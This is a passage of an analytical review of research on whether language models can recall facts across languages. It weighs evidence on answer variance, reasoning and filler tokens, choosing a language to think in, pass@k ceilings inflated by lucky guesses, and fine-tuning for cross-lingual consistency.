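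Piratla and colleagues suggest that temperature zero leads the model into unusual sequences of tokens, which distort the answer. Choosing the most likely token at each step also may not produce the most likely final answer. For example, a model might start its reasoning in one of three ways, with probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 per cent, where the first leads to 1986 and the other two lead to 1992. At temperature zero it would always answer 1986, although 60 per cent of random attempts would reach 1992.

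The effect extended beyond the two examples to the ECLeKTic questions that ask for a year. On these, combining several answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 70 per cent accuracy in target languages at the default temperature and 65 per cent at a temperature of zero.

The answer of 1986 still leaves some doubt about the Kreeda Bharti example. The mathematical model defines bias by the mode, but the researchers report the mean and a smoothed curve. If half the answers were 1986 and the other half were spread around 1998, the mean would be 1992 and a vote would return 1986. Counting how often each year appeared would show whether 1992 was the most common answer.

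### The main test

The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, taking ten answers to each question at the default temperature. They used ECLeKTic and about 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, modified so that some answer options are in other languages. For example, the options for a question about the capital of France might be Paris and Berlin in Latin letters, Rome in Korean and Madrid in Japanese.

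ECLeKTic answers are free text, so the researchers used a separate Google model to convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, they measured the distance between the average embedding of the source-language answers and the average embedding of the answers from all eleven target languages. Even correct answers differ somewhat in their embeddings across languages, so the researchers used the average distance among correct answers as the best achievable value. With ten answers per language, about 90 per cent of questions came within the margin of error of that value, which gives a π of about 0.9.

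For the multiple-choice questions, Piratla and colleagues compared how often the model chose each of the four options with and without the mixed languages. They estimated π at about 0.95. On both tests, the difference between source and target shrank steadily as the number of answers grew from one to ten. They conclude that the gap is mostly unbiased error. Some of the remaining cases may be faulty questions, such as a Japanese translation that asked when an inscription was "published" instead of "issued".

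### What the embeddings can hide

A shrinking distance is not in itself evidence of a shared answer. If D is the true distance between the centres of the source and target answers, V_s and V_t measure the spread around each centre, and N is the number of answers averaged in each language, then for one pair of languages:

- expected squared distance = D² + (V_s + V_t) ÷ N

With D = 3 and both spreads equal to 8, the squared distance falls from 25 for single answers to 10.6 for averages of ten, although the distance between the centres hasn't changed. The squared distance would fall whether the errors were biased or unbiased, so only the level it reaches can distinguish the two.

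That level is hard to interpret on ECLeKTic because the test pools eleven target languages. A model that answers 1992 in ten of them and something else in Hebrew could still have an average close to the Hindi average. The question would then count towards π even if the model could not access the fact in Hebrew. Computing the distance separately for each language would prevent this.

Embeddings can also place two different answers close together. Diskind and colleagues give the example of Rubén Saúl Stiglitz, an Argentine lawyer who studied at the National University of La Plata. A model that reasoned in English named the University of Buenos Aires. A grader would mark that wrong, but the two answers may have similar embeddings because both are Argentine universities. Piratla and colleagues found that the two strongest patterns in their embeddings often reflected the script of the answer,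 so they plotted the third and fourth. Differences in script increase the distance even between correct answers, and a threshold loose enough to accept those answers makes it easier for a wrong one to pass.

The year questions require neither embeddings nor a model to grade the answers. Accuracy on these questions in target languages rose as the number of answers grew, and after ten answers the remaining gap was statistically insignificant in three of four models. This is better evidence for the variance account because it shows that extra attempts improve accuracy. But only about 18 per cent of ECLeKTic questions ask for a year, or roughly 70 source questions, so a gap of several points could remain without reaching significance. Averaging can also overstate accuracy on numerical questions, since wrong guesses of 1982 and 2002 average to a correct answer of 1992.

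The estimate for the multiple-choice test has a different weakness. When the source and mixed versions have different favourite options, the calculation counts only the difference in the probability of the source's favourite, rather than a full mismatch. If a model chooses A six times out of ten in the source version and four times out of ten in the mixed version, where B is the favourite, the question counts as a fifth of a mismatch. The share of questions with the same favourite is therefore lower than 95 per cent. The question also stays in its original language, so the test mostly measures whether the model can recognise translated options, which is easier than recalling a Hindi fact from a Hebrew question.

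### A small biased share can cause a large part of the gap

A π of 0.9 describes all the questions, including those a model answers correctly everywhere and those it gets wrong everywhere. The cross-lingual gap comes from a much smaller group of questions. If a tenth of the questions are biased, and Gemini 2.5 Flash would have answered its usual 59.9 per cent of them correctly in the source language, they could account for up to 6 points of its 10.9-point gap, which is more than half. For GPT-5, the same calculation covers the whole 6-point gap.

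The estimate of π therefore doesn't show that variance causes most of the gap. A more informative figure would be the number of errors that disappear after voting, counting only questions that a model answers reliably in the source language but gets wrong in a target language.

Diskind and colleagues partly checked this by asking models the same question 13 times in the same language. On CLIKE, which covers widely documented facts, majority voting gave 61.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.1 per cent for a single reasoned answer. If most errors had been random lapses on questions where the model's most common answer was correct, voting should have clearly improved accuracy. On ECLeKTic, a selection method that can also choose a less common answer raised accuracy from 44.6 to 50.6 per cent. The gain was about 11 points in Korean and less than one in Hebrew, with standard errors of about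 2.5 points on each figure.

At least one of the 13 answers was correct for 71.6 per cent of the ECLeKTic questions. Diskind and colleagues point out that lucky guesses inflate that figure, but for 21 per cent of the questions a correct answer appeared and was not selected. In many of these cases the model can probably retrieve the fact some of the time but gives a wrong answer more often. Toronto overtaking Ottawa in Llama 2's Chinese answers would be an example. In the mathematical model this counts as biased error, as does a fact that cannot be retrieved at all in the target language. A failed vote therefore does not prove that the fact is absent or retrievable only in another language.

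### When two languages guess alike

The argument also assumes that answers given without access to the fact would be unrelated to the source answer, although a model can still guess from what the question reveals. A model that recognises Kreeda Bharti only as an Indian sports organisation has no reason to suggest 1500 BC. If it guessed evenly between 1950 and 2024, its answers would average 1987 with a standard deviation of about 21 years. The reported spread of 8.4 years is much narrower, which suggests something more specific than even guessing across that range. A useful control would ask the same question about an invented Indian sports organisation. If those answers also clustered around the early 1990s, the closeness to 1992 would be a coincidence.

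Plausible guessing can lead separately trained models to the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Errors coincided more often among more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

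Shared errors can also look certain. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some wrong answers that each gave with high consistency, though the sample was only 46 difficult science questions.

In a fully compartmentalized model, two languages would behave like two separate models. Suppose two models each answer 85 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly and are both wrong on the same 10 per cent. If they choose the same wrong option in 60 per cent of those cases, they agree on 86 per cent of all questions without sharing any storage. Piratla and colleagues could measure this baseline by calculating π with source answers from one model and target answers from another. Only the amount by which π within a single model exceeds that baseline would be evidence of a shared store.

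Guessing alone is unlikely to explain correct answers in the target language, at least for obscure years and names. It is more likely to explain agreement on questions that the model also gets wrong in the source language. Limiting the analysis to facts the model reliably gets right in the source language would remove most of the problem.

### Confidence in one language and the other

If a target distribution is a flatter copy of the source distribution, high confidence in the source language should carry over. Piratla and colleagues define confidence as the probability of the most common answer and derive a lower limit for it in the target language:

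- target confidence ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + (m − 1)^(1 − γ) × ((1 − c) ÷ c)^γ)

Here c is source confidence, m is the number of possible answers, and γ is α_t ÷ α_s. In the example above, c is 0.84, m is 3 and γ is 0.5, which gives a lower limit of 62 per cent, just below the actual 63. The guarantee weakens when there are many possible answers. With 100 answers and the same γ, a source confidence of 99 per cent guarantees only 50 per cent confidence in the target.

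The researchers found that, as predicted, target confidence and the rate at which the two languages agreed both rose with source confidence, most clearly on the year questions. This was true for languages with much text on the web and for those with less.

Storing a fact separately in each language could produce the same relationship. A fact that appears often in Hindi text is also more likely to appear in Hebrew text, so a model could be confident in both languages because it learned the fact twice. Easy questions would strengthen the relationship further. Comparing facts that appeared equally often in the training text would be a stricter test, but only the companies that built these models could run it.

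### Adding translations to the question

Piratla and colleagues also tried to reduce variance by including up to five translations of a question in the same prompt and asking for a single answer. They left out translations in the source language or its script. The table shows percentage accuracy with no translations and with five.

| Model | Source, none | Target, none | Source, five | Target, five |
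|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9 | 49.0 | 57.6 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7 | 58.9 | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.1 | 36.3 | 39.8 | 41.5 |
| GPT-5 | 64.6 | 58.6 | 65.9 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3 | 30.9 | 51.4 | 42.9 |

Accuracy in target languages rose and the gap narrowed in all five models. DeepSeek-R1 gained the most, 12 points, but it also gained 7 points in the source language, so much of its improvement was general.

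The study reports improvements in transfer scores of up to 12 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro (37.2 to 49.3) and GPT-5 (35.4 to 49.1) improved by about that much when they translated the question into another language themselves before answering it. These gains did not come from voting over repeated answers.

Besides making the model's answers more consistent, the translations can help it recognise names. A Hebrew question about Kreeda Bharti, for example, could come with an English version that spells the name in letters the model has probably seen more often. If the model improves because it now recognises the name, the improvement is weak evidence of what repeating the Hebrew question alone would achieve.

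The results by language are also hard to explain as a pure reduction in variance. The researchers treated English and Chinese as languages with plenty of text, and Hebrew and Indonesian as languages with less. Five translations mostly helped with facts from English or Chinese. But when a fact came from Hebrew or Indonesian and the question was asked in the other of the two, GPT-5's rate of answering correctly in both languages fell from 46.6 to 31.0 per cent, and GPT-5 mini's fell from 26.8 to 14.6. The samples are small, and DeepSeek improved slightly. Still, if the models weakly favoured the same answer in every version of the question, combining the versions should not lower the rate this much. Some of the added languages may have led the models towards a wrong answer, or the longer prompt may have made them less accurate.

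### Variance as a symptom

High variance describes how answers behave, but it must have a cause inside the model. Piratla and colleagues say they have not identified that cause. They suggest that pretraining texts in different languages may contradict one another, so that a less confident answer reduces the penalty for being wrong.

An unreliable retrieval route would have the same effect. Suppose a model asked in Hebrew recognises Kreeda Bharti in some attempts and answers 1992, but guesses in the rest, giving 2000 in 20 per cent of guesses and 1992 in 3 per cent. If recognition succeeds in 40 per cent of attempts, the model answers 1992 about 42 per cent of the time and 2000 only 12 per cent, so voting gives the correct year. If recognition succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts, 1992 falls to about 13 per cent, 2000 rises to 18 per cent, and voting gives the wrong year. The fact is stored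 identically in both cases, so whether the error looks unbiased or biased depends on how often the route works and how often the guesses favour the same answer.

The retrieval route could plausibly fail at names. When Piratla and colleagues kept names in their source-language form in target-language questions, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60 to 70 per cent of the accuracy they had lost. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026), the study behind the regression on script, found that supplying names to reasoning models helped much less, by about 2 points. Both studies found that answers to individual questions varied more in languages with less text, but the studies share an author, Cohn, so their findings are not fully independent.

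### How this fits with separate storage

In the models trained by Gaber and colleagues, most facts learned in only one language failed to transfer to others. Random sampling cannot explain this result, because the test scored every multiple-choice option and took the one the model rated most probable, which is the answer that voting is meant to find. Oji and colleagues also compared the probabilities of fixed answers. Even when their model could answer a question in English, the answer it rated most probable in Persian was usually wrong. In the terms of the variance account, these errors are biased.

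The models and facts are too different for either set of results to refute the other. Gaber and colleagues used invented facts and models with at most 7 billion parameters, and Howe and Wingate found almost complete separation only early in the training of small multilingual models. Piratla and colleagues used much larger commercial models and real subjects, many of which probably appear on web pages in several languages. A large model could first learn facts separately in each language and later form links between languages that work only some of the time, which would make its answers unsteady.

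Piratla and colleagues limit their conclusion to languages well represented in training, and expect it to fail for languages a model has never seen. For the languages in ECLeKTic, their results make it implausible that facts learned in one language are completely inaccessible from another, since a model that answers the same question repeatedly in a target language often gives answers that include or centre on the correct one. The results give weaker support to the claim that separate storage plays only a minor part in the gap, because neither π nor the gains from added translations isolate the questions that create the gap.

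## What extra computation recovers: reasoning and changing language

Thinking before answering changes a model's retrieval route, because the model then answers from the text it has just written as well as from the question. Thinking in another language changes the route further. Asking the question again only retries the same route. On WikiProfile, thinking mostly recovered facts that the models had encoded, but that result does not explain why thinking would help with a question such as when Kreeda Bharti began, which requires no reasoning.

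In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason by testing three models that can run with thinking on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Turning thinking on or off doesn't change the weights, so any difference must come from how the model uses what it has stored. The questions, all in English, were 1,000 hard ones from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 simpler ones from EntityQuestions about manufacturers, record labels, authors and spouses. The researchers sampled 100 answers per question in each mode and calculated pass@k, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among k.

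Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets, often by more at large k than at small k. This suggests that thinking helps models reach answers they otherwise could not. If it only made them quicker to settle on answers they could already reach, pass@k with and without thinking should converge as k grows. The gains do not seem to come from splitting questions into steps. About 90 per cent of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step, and the more complex ones gained no more than the rest, though there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

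### Room to compute

Later tokens can draw on what the layers computed for earlier ones, so even meaningless text allows the model more computation. To test whether models make use of it, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's notes with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Single-attempt accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified rose from 20.6 per cent with thinking off to 26.2 per cent with the repeated sentence, and on EntityQuestions from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent.

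Some of this gain could come from the thinking mode itself, if the model had more training in that mode, so the researchers ran a control in which "Let me think." appeared only once. The long version, which repeats the sentence, consistently did better. For example, Gemini was asked what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame admitted Mary Engle Pennington. It wrongly answered 2019 with thinking off and was also wrong after a single "Let me think.", but it correctly answered 2018 after the long version. Its real notes had contained only a restatement of the question and a plan to search the web.

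On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler improved results up to about 2,048 tokens, but more than that made them worse. Filler also never matched real thinking over the full range of k, so the content of the thinking must matter too.

How much the content of the notes matters depends on the number of attempts. On a single attempt with its real notes, Gemini scored 27.9 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9 per cent on EntityQuestions, though on slightly smaller sets of questions. Measured against those scores, the repeated sentence produced roughly three quarters of the gain from thinking on SimpleQA-Verified and more than four fifths on EntityQuestions. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that related facts drive most of the benefit, but their evidence comes from the curves over many attempts. A user who asks once may gain more from the extra computation and the change of mode than from the content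 of the notes.

Extra tokens before the answer could be especially useful for a Hebrew question about an Indian organisation. If the model identifies the name in a layer too late for the next step to use it, the tokens it writes afterwards can use that identification from their first layers. Running the filler experiment on the same facts in Hindi and Hebrew would test this.

### Related facts as a bridge

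Gemini's notes mostly listed possible answers, recalled facts about the topic or planned a search that the model could not run. They rarely contained a chain of logic. Psychologists call it priming when thinking of one thing makes related things easier to remember. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that recalled facts have a similar effect on a model, since each fact it writes becomes context for its next prediction.

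To test this, they had a second model extract the facts from each set of notes and delete any that repeated the question or stated its answer. They then gave Gemini the remaining facts with thinking off. Pass@k was well above what Gemini achieved with a control list of filler sentences of similar length. When the list of facts replaced the notes in thinking mode, Gemini did as well on EntityQuestions as it did with full thinking, using far fewer tokens. Deleting every fact that mentioned the answer at all reduced the benefit but did not remove it.

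In one case, Gemini was asked who the tenth king of Nepal was. With thinking off, it named Jitari Malla. Its notes listed the kings in order, and the list led it to the correct answer, Birendra, even with the line about the tenth king removed. With filler instead, it named the seventh king. The researchers call this a classic example of priming, but a numbered list of nine kings also removes the need to count and rules out nine wrong answers. Facts about the monarchy that named no kings would be a purer test of priming.

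Asked about Kreeda Bharti, a model might write that the name is Hindi, spell it in Devanagari and recall what the organisation does. Each line would bring the text closer to the Hindi article in which the year appeared. WikiProfile's context tests supply such text to the model, whereas a thinking model must write it itself. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write linking facts for a second, unchanged model. This improved the second model's answers, though both models also received some retrieved facts.

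### When the notes are wrong

A model that writes its own context can include false facts in it. Gekhman and colleagues used a version of Gemini with web search to check each fact extracted from 100 sets of notes per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4 per cent of the time when every fact in the notes was true and 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent.

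Hard questions could cause both false notes and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared false and clean notes for the same question. They plotted each question's success rate with false notes against its rate with clean notes and fitted a line. A line through the origin with a slope of 1 would mean no difference between the two rates. The fitted slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

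Those slopes are weaker evidence than they look. Each rate could come from as few as ten sets of notes, and chance variation in the rate on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line. If the true rates ranged evenly from 0 to 100 per cent and every question had exactly ten clean sets, the expected slope would be 0.83 even if false notes did no harm. Most questions probably had more clean sets, which would reduce the distortion, but the average difference within each question would be a better measure.

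Even a clear difference would not establish the cause. If a model mistakes the Hebrew spelling of Kreeda Bharti for another organisation, that one mistake will lead to both false notes and a wrong year. Changing one true fact in the notes to a false one, then letting the model finish, would show how much harm the false fact does by itself.

False notes are still a useful sign that an answer may be wrong. Choosing only attempts whose notes contained facts would raise accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9 to 30.2 per cent, and choosing only those whose facts were all true would raise it to 31.3 per cent. On EntityQuestions, the same two filters would raise accuracy from 56.9 to 58.4 and 59.8 per cent, respectively. Checking the facts requires web search, however, and a system with web search could look up the answer instead.

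### Training a model to search its memory

Most reasoning models were trained to reason on mathematics and programming, which may be poor preparation for recalling facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) first tested whether models reason about facts as well as they can by default. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, by 1.1 points on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and by 1.3 points on Natural Questions, a set of questions from Google searches. It did not help three open models with mathematics. Ma and Hewitt infer that models fall short of their best reasoning by default only when recalling facts, but the added instruction also improved GPT-5.2's accuracy on mathematics by 1.2 points, as much as on facts.

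They then trained GPT-OSS-20B by reinforcement learning on TriviaQA. An exact answer earned 1 point and a longer reply that included the answer earned half a point, with a small penalty for the wrong format. The reward did not depend on the notes. On new TriviaQA questions, exact matches rose from 36.5 to 63.6 per cent, but much of that gain came from learning to give short answers. Accuracy on a more lenient measure, which extracts one answer from the reply before checking it, rose from 60.1 to 70.0 per cent. It also rose from 30.7 to 34.9 per cent on Natural Questions and from 25.5 to 27.6 per cent on HotpotQA, whose questions need several facts. The change on SimpleQA, from 3.5 to 4.1 per cent, was not significant.

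Training the model to imitate its own successful notes gave a smaller gain, to 63.8 per cent on TriviaQA. Training it to imitate bare answers lowered its accuracy to about 26 per cent.

It is less clear that the model learned to search its memory. Its reasoning grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and Ma and Hewitt could not see that it had improved in quality. Often the model just reached the right answer sooner. Before training, it attributed *Plain Tales from the Hills* to an Abdul Hamid after changing its answer several times. After training, its entire reasoning was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling."

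Reinforcement learning can improve recall even when models don't reason before answering. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) told models to answer immediately and rewarded only correct answers. They removed test questions about facts that also appeared in training. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30.2 to 46.4 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 21.4 to 34.1 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B. Across three model families and three sets of questions, the average relative gain was about 27 per cent. Taking a vote over 32 answers from the original models improved accuracy very little.

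Yang and colleagues also recorded how often each model produced the correct answer in 128 attempts before this training. Of the questions a model got wrong in normal use, training fixed about half of those it had answered correctly in 9 to 16 of the attempts, but only 6 to 13 per cent of those it had never answered correctly. After training, one or two attempts often did as well as 16 or 32 had before, so computation spent in training reduced the amount needed to answer a question. The experiments were not cross-lingual, so they do not show that the same training would help a model asked in Hebrew retrieve a fact it learned in Hindi.

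### Telling a model which language to use

Changing language could help in either of the ways that thinking does, and it could also bring the model closer to the text in which it learned the fact. Diskind and colleagues compared ways of changing language in six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. They used about 18,000 CLIKE questions in 13 languages and the ECLeKTic questions in 12, covering 17 languages in total.

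One prompt asked the model to think in the language of the question. Another told it to translate the question into English, answer it there and translate the answer back. A third had it choose the language in which the information was most likely to exist. The most elaborate prompt said that the knowledge might not be in English and asked the model to consider where it probably originated, choose a language, reason step by step in it and translate the answer back. The researchers wrote all the instructions in the language of the question, so a Japanese question came with a Japanese instruction to use English. They also switched off Gemini 2.5 Flash's built-in thinking so they could read all of its reasoning.

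The experiments with more computation used 13 attempts in the question's language, one attempt in every language of a fixed set, or 13 attempts in languages chosen by origin. Another version used less computation by having the model predict the three most useful languages and trying only those. The model then selected a final answer from the attempts. The table shows accuracy in per cent. For the methods with several attempts, the results use majority voting on CLIKE and, on ECLeKTic, a rule that lets the model pick a less common answer.

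| Method | Attempts | CLIKE | ECLeKTic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 54.6 | 38.4 |
| Thinking in the question's language | 1 | 62.1 | 44.6 |
| Through English | 1 | 66.2 | 47.6 |
| Through a freely chosen language | 1 | 70.6 | about 50 |
| Through a language chosen by origin | 1 | 70.4 | 53.1 |
| Through the true source language | 1 | – | 51.0 |
| Through three predicted languages | 3 | 70.6 | 54.8 |
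| Thinking in the question's language | 13 | 61.2 | 50.6 |
| Through every language in the set | 12–13 | 72.3 | 54.0 |
| Through languages chosen by origin | 13 | 75.0 | 59.3 |

Compared with answering directly, thinking in the question's language gained about 7 points on CLIKE and 6 on ECLeKTic. Thinking in English gained 12 and 9, and thinking in a language chosen by the fact's origin gained 16 and 15. Changing language improved transfer in all six models, but the standard errors for these figures are the size expected from one model, so the exact gains may not apply to the others.

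Having a model answer in two languages within one attempt did not help. When it answered in a chosen language and then in English, the answer stayed the same 99 per cent of the time. Once the first answer is in the text, the model mostly repeats it, so the second answer is not an independent attempt.

### Why the comparison has to be at similar cost

Even "Let me think." improves recall, so a method could score better just because it writes more text. Diskind and colleagues found that thinking in a language chosen by origin used as many tokens as thinking in the question's language, but gained more than twice as much on both benchmarks. A single attempt in a chosen language also beat 13 attempts in the question's language, by 9 points on CLIKE and 2.5 on ECLeKTic. The 13 attempts used far more computation, so computation alone cannot explain the difference.

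The researchers conclude that the change of language is the main cause, but their prompts differ in other ways. The one that performed best on ECLeKTic also tells the model to consider where the knowledge comes from, which is a useful hint in any language. A fairer control for a question in Hebrew would tell the model to consider the origin of the fact and then reason about it in Hebrew. Equal token budgets can also favor English, because the same number of tokens can hold fewer words of reasoning in Hebrew.

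The benefit also depends heavily on the language of the question. The next table shows CLIKE accuracy for single attempts, in per cent.

| Question in | Direct | Thinking in that language | Through English | Language chosen by origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.5 | 72.6 | 66.5 | 75.5 |
| French | 64.4 | 70.7 | 70.5 | 74.9 |
| Russian | 50.2 | 58.1 | 63.8 | 67.5 |
| Hebrew | 49.4 | 62.2 | 67.9 | 70.2 |
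| Arabic | 43.3 | 52.1 | 58.8 | 67.0 |
| Japanese | 39.3 | 52.6 | 67.2 | 66.8 |

For English questions, choosing which language the model thought in added only 3 points to the gain from thinking in English. For French questions, thinking in French helped as much as switching to English. Switching away from the question's language helped much more for the four languages in other scripts. Because CLIKE's facts are widely documented, switching seems to help more by avoiding a language in which the model recalls facts poorly than by finding the one language that holds the fact.

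In one such example from Diskind and colleagues, the model was asked in Japanese which company built the Preconsa district. Going through English, it rendered the name as "Prikon" and found nothing. When it could choose a language, it identified the subject as probably Spanish, restored the spelling and named a company called Preconsa. The answer is in the district's name, so changing language may have repaired the name without retrieving any stored fact.

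If a subject is associated with a particular language, thinking in that language may also make the facts a model recalls more accurate. *x1* (2026) reports that models trained to think in the language associated with a culture recalled fewer relevant facts per question, but that 6 to 8 per cent more of them were correct. This greater accuracy would strengthen priming and reduce the risk of false context.

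### When a chosen language beats the source language

On ECLeKTic, the model scored 53.1 per cent when it chose the language for each question itself and 51.0 per cent when every question was sent to its true source language. If the model could retrieve a fact only through its source language, such as a Hindi fact only through Hindi, always using the source language should have given the best possible result.

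The two figures are hard to compare because their prompts differed. The prompt for choosing by origin asked for step-by-step reasoning. Diskind and colleagues print no separate prompt for the true source language, so they probably used their standard one, which only asks the model to translate and answer. When the model chose a language freely, also without reasoning, it scored about 50 per cent, slightly below the true source. Without reasoning, choosing therefore seems no better than being given the true source, and the extra 2 points may come from reasoning. The difference is also small, and the reported standard errors of 0.7 points treat the 12 versions of each question as independent, although they all depend on the same fact. For questions in Japanese, the true source was ahead, by 54.9 to 50.3 per cent.

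Even so, the results do not fit the simple view that a fact can be retrieved only in its source language. If that were true, translating a Hebrew question about a Hindi fact into English should help little. But going through English, which is not the source language for most of these facts, produced nearly three quarters of the gain from going through the true source language. For questions in Hebrew, the two did almost equally well, at 47.7 and 48.2 per cent.

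Mislabelled sources could explain part of this, since a model may have read more about a subject in English than in the language of the subject's Wikipedia article. In that case, the language the model chose could be a better choice than the labelled one. If the labels are right, the results are evidence against facts being stored where only one language can reach them. However, they cannot show whether the model uses a shared store or a second copy learned from English pages.

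### How luck raises the ceiling

Diskind and colleagues also counted how often at least one attempt was correct, which gives a ceiling for any method of selecting among the attempts. On CLIKE, the ceiling was 86.3 per cent with one attempt in each of 13 languages and 76.1 per cent with 13 attempts in the question's language, compared with 54.6 per cent for one direct answer. On ECLeKTic, the figures were 79.3, 71.6 and 38.4 per cent. The higher CLIKE ceiling does not by itself establish that the models hold more than four fifths of the facts and merely fail to select them.

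Lucky guesses can inflate these figures considerably. If each independent guess has a chance g of being right, then over n attempts:

- chance of at least one correct guess = 1 − (1 − g)^n

If the chance g of guessing correctly is 10 per cent on each attempt, the chance of at least one correct guess in 13 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^13, or about 75 per cent. It falls to about 49 per cent when g is 5 per cent, and to about 12 per cent when g is 1 per cent.

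A hypothetical model that always retrieved 49.6 per cent of CLIKE's facts and guessed the rest, with a 10 per cent chance of being correct on each guess, would give a correct direct answer 54.6 per cent of the time, exactly as observed. With 13 attempts, it would give at least one correct answer 87 per cent of the time, slightly more often than in the experiment, even though the extra attempts retrieved nothing. Real guesses are not all equally likely to be correct, and a model that repeats the same guess gains nothing from repetition. But the example shows that a ceiling of 86 per cent does not prove hidden knowledge.

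The 10-point advantage of many languages over one has the same problem, because attempts in 13 languages probably produce more varied guesses. A model that has not stored an artist's birthplace may output Rome in Italian, Madrid in Spanish and Moscow in Russian, and so cover more possibilities than 13 guesses in Hebrew would. One could roughly estimate how much this variety contributes by choosing a wrong answer of the right type in advance and counting how often the attempts include it.

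Other studies that draw many samples have a similar problem. A guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the 100 attempts that Gekhman and colleagues used, and a 92 per cent chance in the 256 that Yang and colleagues used. Gekhman and colleagues reduced the risk of lucky guesses on EntityQuestions by selecting relations with many possible answers, but thinking could still raise pass@k partly by making the guesses more varied.

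Accuracy after selection is safer evidence, because a lucky answer counts only if the model selects it from the others. By this measure, trying every language gained 18 points over a direct answer on CLIKE and 16 on ECLeKTic. The accuracy the model can reach probably lies between these results and the ceilings, which are 14 points higher on CLIKE and 25 points higher on ECLeKTic.

Trying many languages also raised agreement between answers in different languages from 49.8 to 74.1 per cent. Better accuracy alone would have raised it to 68.1 per cent. Shared errors should account for some of the remaining 6 points, because trying the same set of languages for a Russian and a Japanese question will tend to produce the same errors in both.

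### Training for the same answer in every language

Changing language uses extra tokens for every question. *PolyFact* compares four kinds of additional training that could make the change unnecessary, all using its multiple-choice questions in 12 languages. Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest, trains the model to imitate correct answers in each language separately. DCO makes each option's probability more similar across languages, and CM-Align uses the model's English answers as the standard for its answers in other languages.

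The fourth method is reinforcement learning on all 12 versions of a question together. Each correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong option earns nothing, and a reply that is not among the options loses half a point. If all 12 answers are correct, the model gets a bonus point. Because the method scores all versions of a question as one group, questions that the model answers correctly in some languages but not in others have the most influence on training.

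Guessing was also a problem in the first version of this dataset, where always picking the option that was most often correct elsewhere scored 70 per cent without any language model. This strategy picks the same option in every language, so a model using it would have seemed to share knowledge across all 12. After the researchers replaced the wrong options, the strategy scored 29 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from blind guessing.

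In KLAR, the more demanding test, the model has to write the answer itself. The table shows the starting accuracy in per cent, then the change in percentage points after each kind of training, for seven languages in the training data and ten outside it.

| Training | OLMo 2, trained languages | OLMo 2, other languages | Qwen 2.5, trained languages | Qwen 2.5, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
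| None | 24.6 | 13.3 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +1.3 | −0.3 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
| DCO | +6.3 | +4.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| CM-Align | +11.8 | +8.9 | +5.6 | +3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | +8.4 | +5.9 | +9.4 | +8.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning gave the largest gains on *PolyFact*'s multiple-choice questions, 4.1 points for OLMo and 6.9 for Qwen in the languages with the most text, but little of that carried over to written answers. Training the model to follow its own English worked best for OLMo, which learned mostly from English text, while reinforcement learning worked best for Qwen, whose training was more multilingual. The models also improved in languages that the training never used, which is hard to explain as learning new facts. They were probably using stored facts better, or writing answers in a form that the test accepts.

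It is less certain that the training narrowed the gap between languages. *PolyFact* reports that reinforcement learning brought OLMo's weakest and strongest languages closer together, based on relative gains of 162 per cent in Arabic, 107 per cent in Japanese and 17 per cent in English. But in absolute terms, Arabic gained 12.8 points, English about 11, Japanese 8.7 and Chinese 5.4, so English moved further ahead of Japanese and Chinese.

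In some of the remaining failures, the model gives the right answer in the wrong language. When a Spanish question called for "Londres", the logit lens showed "London" near the top of OLMo's ranking in the later layers, with the Spanish form far below. After reinforcement learning, the Spanish form overtook it. But training introduced nearly as many of these errors as it fixed. Questions answered by proper names make up 55 per cent of KLAR, but they accounted for 76 per cent of the answers that got worse in French and 73 per cent in Spanish. *PolyFact* takes its answers from Wikidata, which often lists people and companies under their English names even in other languages, so the reward could train the model to use the English form.

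The analysis of these errors may describe an earlier version of the trained model, because it lists Russian as the only language that got worse overall, while the main results show declines only in Greek and Hebrew. KLAR's test also compares spellings, so "London" and "Paris" count as equally wrong in Spanish when the answer is "Londres". Scoring the fact and the language separately would show how many of the remaining errors are retrieval failures.

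## Telling a missing fact from a costly route

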